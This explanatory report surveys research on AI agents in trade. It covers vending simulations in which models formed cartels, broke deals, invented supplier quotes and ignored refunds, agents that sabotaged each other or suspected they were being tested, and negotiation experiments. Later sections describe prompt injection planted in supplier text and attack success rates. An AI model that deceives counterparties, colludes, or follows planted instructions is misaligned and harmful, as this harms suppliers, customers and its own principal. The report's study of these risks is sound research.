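Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It tried to divide the market by product category, and it agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. It also offered rivals discounted wholesale goods if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Although its job was to run one machine, it planned to install a second.

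Opus 5 treated its suppliers and customers little better. It invented cheaper offers from competing suppliers to push down its purchase prices. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds that it should have paid.

The game's design means that an agent loses little by breaking a promise. Anthropic has pointed out that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, and the Arena's pseudonyms and silent managers closely reproduce those conditions. Firms that trade with each other for years have contracts and remember past dealings, so an agent that breaks a promise between them should face greater consequences, provided the other firm notices.

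### No cartels in September, but plenty of lies

Andon Labs ran another Arena round in September 2026, with four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

All three models lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

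Opus 5.5 met that definition in at least two runs. In one, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were what its previous distributor had charged. It also said that distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier matched the $1.00, so the lie cut the price of a soda by about a quarter.

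Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to cut its price for a soda from $2.55 to $2.45, then almost immediately, and falsely, told another supplier that it was already paying $2.45. It also lied to rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments from the suppliers that had sent them. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

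Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 told the quoted lies in solo runs, with no competitors. A firm can't rule out this kind of deception by keeping its agent away from rivals, because a supplier and a profit target are enough for it to occur. Opus 5.5 no longer formed cartels, as Opus 5 had, but it still invented quotes, which shows that good behaviour in one area need not extend to another.

### Does misconduct pay?

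Press reports have made this question harder to answer by mixing up two scores. Opus 5's average of $11,182, a record at the time, comes from the single-player game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both present it as the result of competition, which gives the impression that Opus 5 beat its rivals by cheating them. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

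| Model | Price cartels in the Arena | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Proposed and broke them | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Opus 5 (July) | Took part in all six games | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | None | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | None | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | None | $10,537 | $7,930 |

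Arena balances depend on who else is playing, so they are only comparable within a round. The most dishonest model did not reliably make the most money. Opus 5 broke far more agreements than GPT-5.6 Sol and finished behind it. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and still beat Fable 5, which finished last. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in Andon Labs' tests, averaged $15,515 playing alone, more than any model in the table. But GPT-6 Sol lied and won three of its four Arena games.

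Individual lies can be profitable, as the soda quote was, but over a whole year other skills seem to matter more. Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, neither of which requires lying.

An honest model may still cost a firm more to run. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees to OpenAI, while GPT-6 Sol reaches 93% of Astra's score for $104. A buyer who compares models only on earnings and running costs would probably choose Sol, even though it lies.

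### How Opus 5 could also do well on Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 seems to contradict the July results. According to TechFeed, the company announced in late July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs' findings became public within days of that announcement.

A model can have a low overall deception rate and still deceive often in one kind of work. Suppose a test covers 100 situations, and only two let a model make money at someone else's expense. A model that lied only in those two would have a deception rate of 2%, and would look better than an older model that was honest in business but lied in five everyday situations.

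Some of what Opus 5 did in the Arena was also not deception in the ordinary sense. It ignored refund requests without lying to the customers, and a model that openly proposes a cartel to a rival isn't deceiving that rival. The length of the game also matters, because a model that manages a business over thousands of messages repeatedly faces the same incentive to misbehave, while a short test conversation may present it only once.

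The Arena resembles a purchasing agent's work more closely than a general audit does, but it includes far fewer runs. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider the results too limited to rank models confidently.

### The models know it is a simulation

The researchers also acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation. A person who lies at poker may be honest at work, and a model that cheats simulated suppliers might behave well with real ones. Some of Fable 5's reasoning supports this objection. It thought it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway".

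Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can do so reliably. The newest results strengthen his reply. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player game and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went out of business, the model took it for a trap. It also treated customer complaints as test questions and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake.

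In Vending-Bench those suspicions were partly correct. But real suppliers also go bankrupt and real customers also complain, so an agent that takes such events as signs of a test may conclude that it is in one while it is spending a firm's money. Any rule it applies only to real people would then fail to protect them. Suspicion may also reduce profits. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth with $9,628, against $16,484 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, although Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the gap.

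A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would, and GPT-6 Astra's clean record may reflect this. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows even more signs of such awareness. The true rate of misconduct could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in simulations.

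Evidence from real trade would help most, but there is very little of it. In Anthropic's office shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the opposite mistake and gave goods away, but that model is much older. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models now think up their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. All 15 businesses it lists are losing money, and they have made 12 sales between them, too few to tell how the models treat customers or suppliers.

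### Is it just bluffing?

A second objection is that the results are valid but not alarming. Buyers exaggerate, sellers expect it, and the simulated suppliers use tricks of their own. On this view, an agent that claims to have a better offer is doing what a human buyer might routinely do.

Andon Labs distinguishes asking for a low price, which it regards as normal negotiation, from inventing a price history to get one. This is reasonable because a supplier who hears that a buyer can't pay more than $1.00 knows this is a bargaining position and can treat it sceptically, but may have no way to check a claim that another wholesaler charges $1.00. Plenty of human buyers also invent prices, and where the law separates bluffing from fraud is a different question.

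The objection is much weaker outside price negotiations. A customer with an expired Snickers bar isn't bargaining, and neither is a supplier that forgets to send an invoice or a shopper who pays a cartel's price.

An agent may also bluff without anyone at the firm having decided that it should. A human buyer chooses each bluff knowingly, and a manager can tell the buyer where to stop. An agent makes these choices itself and may contact thousands of suppliers, as Walmart's does. If it invents quotes, the firm ends up with a large written record of a practice nobody there approved.

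### Sabotage without a profit motive

Agents can act against each other even when no money is at stake. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, on a shared computer, in another programming language. Each copy had a different target language, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

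All the models quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out by force, or never reached a settlement, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure makes the result look slightly better than it was, because some of those episodes involved a lockout first. In those cases, a Mythos agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at getting along and can use force sooner. In a business, a later truce may not undo the damage.

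This experiment is harder to dismiss as artificial than the vending games, because Anthropic modelled it on behaviour it had seen in real deployment. It applies most directly to agents inside one firm, because all three copies had extensive control over the shared computer, and a firm rarely gives a rival's agent that kind of access. Two departments running agents with contradictory goals on the same pricing system would come much closer to the test conditions.

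### Training a model to win customers

In the Arena, the pressure on agents came from their instructions. A firm can also build that pressure into a model by training it on whatever wins the most business. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated contests for customers, votes and social media attention.

| Contest | Gain from training | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
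| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

In each contest, dishonesty grew by a larger percentage than success did. The percentages don't show how common deception was at the start, and it could still be rare after a large rise, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The audiences were also simulated. Real customers can return a product that doesn't match its advertisement, which would make some of this deception less profitable than in the experiment.

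The problem appeared even when El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. A firm that trains its sales agent on completed sales therefore can't rely on an honesty instruction in the system prompt to undo the effect. Firms that never train a model may create a weaker version of the same pressure if they test several system prompts and keep the one that sells the most.

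## How agents bargain and who gets the worse deal

Most of the misconduct in the vending simulations helped, or was meant to help, the firm whose agent committed it. But an agent can also cost its own firm money by bargaining badly, even if nobody lies.

Suppose a buyer's reservation price for a machine part is $100 and the seller's is $60, which is what the part costs to make, so the surplus is $40. At a price of $85, the seller gets $25 of it, or 62.5%, and the buyer gets $15. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both better off than no deal. So if both agents know their limits and keep to them, a signed contract shows only that the price fell in that range.

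### What theory predicts

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational parties would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers. In his model, each round of delay multiplies the deal's value by a fraction, b for the buyer and s for the seller. A patient party has a fraction close to 1.

Whoever makes an offer only has to match what the other side could get by refusing it and making the next offer. Call the buyer's share x when the buyer makes the offer, and the seller's share y when the seller does. Then x = 1 − s × y and y = 1 − b × x, which together give:

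x = (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

If b and s are both 0.9, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 53% of the surplus and pays about $79 for the part. If b is only 0.4, perhaps because the buyer's production line has stopped, the buyer's share falls to 16% and the price rises to $93.75. If the seller is in a hurry instead, with s at 0.4 and b at 0.9, the price drops to $62.50. The seller accepts the first offer in all three cases, because both sides can calculate what they would get by waiting.

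Real parties can't do this calculation because each hides its reservation price. A buyer who expects strong sales has an incentive to pretend otherwise, so the seller has a reason to hold out and see whether the buyer is bluffing.

### How closely agents follow the theory

Liang and Xu judged the agents in their simulated supply negotiations against a version of this theory in which only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The seller makes the product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The agents could send messages alongside their formal offers, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree within ten rounds. The prompts gave them the profit formulas and each side's patience, but did not suggest a strategy.

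Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first negotiated against copies of themselves. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the surplus that the best possible contract would have produced. However, they took about three rounds to agree, where the theory predicts 1.25. After subtracting the value lost to delay, they kept 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in theory. Most firms would lose less to delay because a round between two programs takes seconds, but losses of this size are realistic if a manager has to approve each offer.

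The more patient agent got a larger share of the surplus, as the theory predicted, but the effect was weaker than predicted. When the seller was much more patient, the theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, and it got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, the theory predicted 91%, and it got 71%. All nine models settled closer to an even split than the theory predicted. This helps the less patient side, but a firm that can wait would give up part of its advantage.

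In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and they attribute 90% of that explained variation to patience. The company that made the model was not one of the four factors.

Patience was also a number in the prompt that both agents could see. A firm could therefore give its agent more patience than the firm really has. Liang and Xu found that choosing this number well raised the firm's payoff, although the best value depended on the model and on whether the agent was buying or selling. In a real negotiation, the other side would not see the number and would have to guess it from how long the agent held out, so the setting may have less effect.

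Going first hardly mattered, since buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't. The content of the opening offer may have mattered more. Buyers who opened asked for about 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low, which nearly gave away their private information about demand. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two, although in theory they should have used the first offer to find out which kind of buyer they faced. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus and did well against other companies' models.

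Whether agents could exchange messages also affected the split between buyer and seller. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations with itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's two stronger models, the same change shifted the split towards sellers.

### The model on each side

Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually gets more. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 37.9% of the surplus. The buyer's share fell to 35.2% when the weaker GPT-5-mini was the buyer, and rose to 52.3% when GPT-5-mini was the seller instead. Using the weaker model therefore cost the seller's principal much more than it cost the buyer's. One reason seems to be that GPT-5.2 conceded more slowly. As a seller, it held out almost half a round longer than GPT-5-mini.

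Between companies the pattern is less simple. These are the buyer's shares of the surplus when the three strongest models in the study met each other and themselves:

| Buyer | Against a GPT-5.2 seller | Against a Gemini-3-Pro seller | Against a Qwen3-Max seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu emphasize Gemini more, because it had the highest average as a buyer against other companies' models. But that average was raised by matches against Qwen, the weakest seller, and Qwen's own average included no such matches. A retailer that chose Qwen3-Max for its purchasing results and then also used it for sales would have sold on worse terms than with any other model tested.

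All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already out of date, and newer models may bargain quite differently. The dependence on role is more likely to last, since it appeared in all three pairings. A firm can check for it in its own model by having the model play both sides.

### Unequal agents trading real goods

Prompts that state the profit formula leave out much of what makes bargaining hard. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to ordinary trade, because the 69 employees who took part were trading their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the system prompt for their agent, which had $100 to spend.

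Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made the 186 deals, from more than 500 listed items, and people then met to hand over the goods.

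The stronger model got better results on most measures:

| Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price for the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the models were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average price was about $20, so each price effect is roughly an eighth of the price. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to pursue, which could exaggerate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

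An agent's opening offer can carry through to the final price. Opus asked for $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed, and it sold for $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Of the $30 difference in sale price, $20 was already there in the asking prices.

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked what they thought. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

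Anthropic concludes that the people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness scores support this quite well. The rankings are weaker evidence, because a split of 17 to 11 could also occur if people noticed a little but the sample was too small to prove it. Even so, a firm's customer or supplier would have a harder time spotting a gap of two or three dollars, because they see only one outcome, while these participants could compare four side by side.

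Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one bargains better. But Liang and Xu's results for the two GPT models suggest the same thing. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report, so does a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues of how model size affects negotiation.

### Instructions matter less than expected, and knowledge matters more

Some of the 69 participants told their agents to be tough. One wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another worried about seeming like a haggler to his colleagues. Sellers who gave tough instructions got about $6 more per item sold, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, toughness had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received or what buyers paid. The participants chose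 their own instructions, so this was not a controlled test.

For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade it for one they would like. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports 201 participants. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

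Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to help make sure everyone got a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. A business may therefore gain more from switching models than from refining the tone of a system prompt.

According to Clubic, the score was based on Claude's ranking of the books, which was only an estimate of what the person wanted. Participants had also ranked ten books themselves, and when two of those books were compared, the agent agreed with its principal about which was better 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This weakness in the score matters for firms because an agent could trade very well by its own ranking and still get a book its principal didn't want. Anthropic found that the agents' limited knowledge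 of people's preferences explained most of the market's shortfall, and that the trading itself went well.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal exactly the same snowboard he already owned. A purchasing agent that doesn't know what is in the warehouse could make the same mistake with printer paper. Better bargaining would lower the price but wouldn't prevent the unneeded purchase.

Other researchers have found that prompts matter a good deal. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large negotiation competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that bargained over things like jobs and rental contracts. They identified prompt strategy as a central influence on the results. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also found that outcomes varied with who wrote the prompt. These findings may be compatible with Anthropic's, because people who enter a competition work hard on tactics rather than just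 telling an agent to be tough. A firm should probably not expect much from an instruction like that, but a well-tested strategy could be worth the effort.

### Agents that accept losing deals

An agent that gets a poor share of the surplus still gains from the deal, but some agents in Liang and Xu's experiment signed contracts that lost money for their own side. They did so even though the prompt told them to reject any such offer and no outsider had tampered with them.

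With the weakest model from each company, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a deal like this, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the strongest. Nearly all of these deals came from two models that don't reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was also in the weakest group but can reason, had a rate of 2.9%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the oldest models, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reasoning from that of newer training.

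Buyers made 109 of the 138 mistakes. Their calculation is harder, because a seller only has to check that the payment exceeds $30 times the quantity, while a buyer has to allow for unsold stock. For example, a buyer might expect demand of 80 units, give or take 10, and order 80. If demand follows a bell curve, the buyer will sell about 76 units on average, worth $4,560, because demand will sometimes fall short of 80 and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when demand is higher. A buyer that counts on selling all 80 units for $4,800 might agree to pay $4,700, expecting a $100 profit, when it would lose $140 on average.

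A spending limit in a system prompt is the same kind of instruction as "reject deals that lose money", so a weak model could probably break it too. Liang and Xu did not test budgets, but they cite a 2025 warning by Zhu and colleagues of erratic behaviour and losses when agents bargain for consumers. The strongest models of that year already made almost none of these errors in the supply game. The remaining risk is mainly for firms that use a small or old model to save money, or that give a good model a contract whose costs are much harder to work out than $30 a unit.

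### An auction in which honesty pays

A firm could try to avoid the problem by choosing rules under which nobody needs to bargain well. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the part is worth $100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is $90, any bid above that wins the part for $90, and a bid of $85 misses a $10 gain. If the best rival bid is $110, the bidder can win only by overpaying. Bidding exactly $100 is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the others do, which is why economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

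Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this type 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so once (3.3% of trials), although its other bids were close.

The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the inexact bids wasted nothing. They could still shift money between buyer and seller, because the runner-up's bid sets the price. If the runner-up values the item at $90 and bids $88, the seller loses $2. This loss is small, and two models are too few to show how common inexact bidding is. But even though bidding one's true value is provably the best strategy, agents may not follow it, so a firm that relies on such an auction should check what they actually bid.

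### Is it unfair to have the better agent?

Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, says the problem for builders of such agents is how to make a machine loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. One answer is that the other side needs little protection. Firms have always paid for good negotiators, and few people think a supplier cheats by sending its most experienced salesperson. Haiku's users also mostly gained from their trades, though by less. A weak model is also far easier to replace than a weak sales team.

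Agents might even narrow the gap. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that they will make it much cheaper to search for, negotiate and carry out a deal, and cheaper bargaining is worth most to people who currently accept the first price they see. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition, says in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* that agents could give people who can't afford a professional negotiator something like one.

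Vaccaro also sees the opposite danger, that the best systems stay with the wealthy and add to their existing advantages. The advantage of a better model seems to differ from ordinary negotiating skill in its scale and in how hard it is to notice. A firm can use the same model against thousands of small suppliers at once, far more than a talented human negotiator could handle, and any edge the model has will apply in most of those talks. People who lose to a skilled human can often find out by comparing notes or hiring someone better, but in Project Deal, people who had the worse agent rated their deals as fair as people with the better agent did.

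The comparison with human skill seems right for two companies that chose their own models and have the staff to test them. It is much less convincing for a shopper who uses whatever agent came with a phone, or a small supplier that doesn't know what a better model would have got, because they can't correct a disadvantage they don't know about. How large that disadvantage will be is uncertain, because Anthropic measured it among colleagues, in a market it did not set up to be especially competitive, with models a year older than today's.

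### What a count of closed deals hides

The number of deals closed is easy to track but barely distinguishes good agents from bad ones. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the strongest models reached agreement 100% of the time and the weakest 96.8%. Albayaydh and Zhao found rates of about 97% and 93% for their two models when the agents could bargain freely. Kirshner and colleagues (2026), cited by Liang and Xu, found that language models are more inclined to agree than people are. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that training models to please users makes them concede too early.

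Excluding losses from delay, failed talks accounted for only 24% of the surplus that Liang and Xu's agents wasted. Contracts that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms, such as the wrong quantity, accounted for 63%, and contracts that lost money for at least one side accounted for 12%. Both kinds of contract would count as successes in a tally of closed deals, as would the tungsten cubes that the agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) sold at a substantial loss, and the duplicate snowboard.

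Here is how three buying agents might perform in ten negotiations each for the $100 part, with invented numbers:

| Agent | Deals closed | Prices paid | Gain to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $95 each | $50 |
| B | 8 | $80 each | $160 |
| C | 10 | Eight at $95, two at $110 | $20 |

Agent B walked away twice, so a firm that ranked the three agents by deals closed would put it last, even though it earned more than the other two combined.

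To fill in the final column, the firm has to decide what the part is worth before the talks begin. Even then it can't tell what share of the surplus it got, because it doesn't know the seller's cost, which was $60. To the firm, agent A's steady $95 looks just like the price a good negotiator would get if all its suppliers had high costs.

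## How a hostile counterparty exploits an agent

An agent that bargains badly can lose money even to an honest counterparty. A dishonest counterparty can increase the loss, because the agent uses whatever the counterparty writes to decide what to do next. The counterparty may draw out the agent's limits, plant instructions in its messages, lie about itself or its competitors, or appear under many names.

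### Revealing the limit

In the earlier bargaining example, the buyer would pay up to $100 for a machine part and gained $15 at a price of $85. Once the seller learns the buyer's limit, it can hold out for $98, which leaves the buyer a gain of $2. The buyer's agent will probably accept, because $98 is within its limit and a $2 gain is better than nothing.

The agent's negotiating limit is usually in its system prompt, so a single careless sentence can reveal it. Models are trained to answer questions and explain themselves, which is useful in most office work but not in a negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agents reveal their limits, using the SovereignNegotiation-Bench test.

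The agents in Liu's test acted for a person in 18 kinds of dispute or sale, such as refunds, hospital bills and car purchases. The person's instructions gave a price the agent could accept alone, a range in which it had to ask first, and a limit it could never pass. Some instructions also required consent before the agent shared a document, or barred it from disclosing a fact that would be tempting to mention, such as an inheritance during talks about a hospital bill. Liu scripted the counterparty so that each disclosure changed its offers in a fixed way. Once the agent disclosed its limit, the counterparty offered exactly that amount and didn't change its offer again.

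Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They revealed their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one negotiation, even the best performer told an internet provider that its client would settle for a $165 credit but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and the deal closed at $145.

Agents mostly volunteered the limit. They revealed it only about one percentage point more often when the counterparty probed for secrets than when it cooperated.

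Depending on the model, agents also disclosed a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis or an account balance, in 3% to 33% of negotiations. In 2% to 23%, they agreed to terms or shared a document without the approval they needed. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved a breach of some kind.

To measure the effect of disclosure, Liu wrote a simple rule-based negotiator that revealed no private information, and it captured 70% of the best achievable gain. When Liu added one sentence stating its limit, the same program captured nothing. Liu also added such a sentence to the first messages of two language models. In negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the sentence, and where the model had not already revealed its limit, the addition reduced the model's gain by about 30% of the best achievable gain.

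These losses are close to a worst case, because Liu's counterparty always exploits what it learns. Liu notes that today's language-model counterparties often fail to use a limit they have obtained. The tested models also ran with little or no reasoning, and none was a leading commercial model. A firm should expect to lose less to an ordinary supplier's agent than to a seller that sets out to exploit buyers.

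A firm can keep the agent from revealing its $100 limit by storing the limit in separate software that tells the agent only whether an offer is acceptable. A patient seller could still estimate the limit from the offers the agent rejects. Alternatively, the firm can give the agent a limit of $90 and have a person decide on anything higher. If the agent leaked that limit, the price might be about $88, still $12 below the firm's actual limit. However, deals with suppliers that need $95 would take longer.

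### Instructions planted in a supplier's text

A purchasing agent has to read what suppliers send it, including quotes, product descriptions and draft contracts. Prompt injection is possible because this material reaches the model as text, just as its principal's instructions do, and the model has no certain way to tell the two apart.

In one of Liu's negotiations, the counterparty used a fake automated compliance check in its message to demand identity details. The agent replied with its client's home address and passport number. Across the 17 models, agents followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. The rates for single models are rough, since one model's rate was 57%, 46% and 47% in three repeats of the test. Larger models were not reliably safer. In Google's Gemma family, the smallest model followed 5% of the planted instructions and the largest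 followed 31%.

Planted text can also determine who gets an order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. Some businesses put fake system instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, this often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 nearly so. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable when the planted text claimed an emergency. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

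### When an attacker can try 200 times

A supplier can plant instructions in every email, revised quote and product page it sends, and it can change the wording after each failure. The success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor measure of how safe an agent is. The safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026), gave success rates for both one attempt and 200. An automated attacker, trained against earlier Claude models, tried to plant instructions in 40 programming scenarios. Anthropic measured the results with and without the detectors it runs alongside the model in most of its agent products.

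| Model, with reasoning on | Success rate of one attempt | Scenarios where at least one of 200 attempts worked | One attempt, with detectors | 200 attempts, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 90.0% | 3.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.3% | 60.0% | 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 2.1% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With detectors on, a single attempt against Opus 4.7 worked less than once in 200 tries, yet a persistent attacker succeeded in a quarter of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

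1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0043 and n = 200, this gives 58%. The measured 25% is lower because the successes were concentrated in ten of the 40 scenarios. A firm therefore learns more by finding its agent's weakest tasks than by looking at an average.

An attacker can also send the same text to many firms. A planted sentence that works 0.43% of the time would still succeed against about four agents in a thousand.

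These were programming tasks, and the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, so a typical supplier would succeed much less often. A test by the security company Gray Swan is closer to a purchasing agent's work, because some of its attacks sought unauthorised payments. In that test, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success against Opus 4.8. But the test reused attacks that people had developed against older models, and Anthropic considers them relatively simple for current ones. The true risk in procurement could be higher or lower. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so all these rates describe models that many firms will have replaced.

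When Opus 4.8 browsed the web, detectors cut the share of successful attack attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%. They made no clear difference against an attacker with 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through the screen.

A firm can also limit the damage from a successful injection. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for its principal, so a firm can separate those powers. A model without access to confidential data or payment tools can read the supplier's text and pass on only the price, quantity and delivery date in fixed fields. This keeps planted instructions from being passed on, although the supplier can still give a false price. The firm can also stop dealing with a supplier after the first attempt it detects, which prevents further attempts.

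### Lies about identity, quality and other offers

A counterparty can exploit an agent without hijacking it, by telling lies that the agent believes. It may claim to be an authorised dealer, promise a certified product or invent a cheaper rival. Anthropic points out that developers mostly test agents on following instructions, so the agents get little practice with people who lie to them.

GPT-5.1 did poorly at running a simulated vending machine business partly because it trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism reports that it once paid a supplier before it had an order specification. In Andon Labs' Arena simulation, GLM-5 reportedly posed as another agent's teammate. Selling agents can also be exploited, as when a simulated supplier matched a soda price that Opus 5.5 had invented.

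Crude lies seem to be becoming less effective. In the Microsoft market, fake awards and invented health warnings about competitors had little effect on the strongest models, although the small open-weight ones paid more to businesses that used fake awards or reviews. In Liu's test, an invented legal cap on payments or a false deadline made almost no difference to how well agents represented their clients. Having exact limits to compare each offer with may have protected those agents, but an agent judging whether a steel supplier is reputable has no such number to use.

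Anthropic tested whether agents can work out who is lying. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources because it couldn't see the facts itself. One source lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest sources had said. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

As the bad source lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Judging a source is harder in a real purchase, because the buyer often has only one source for a claim about quality and learns whether it was true after paying.

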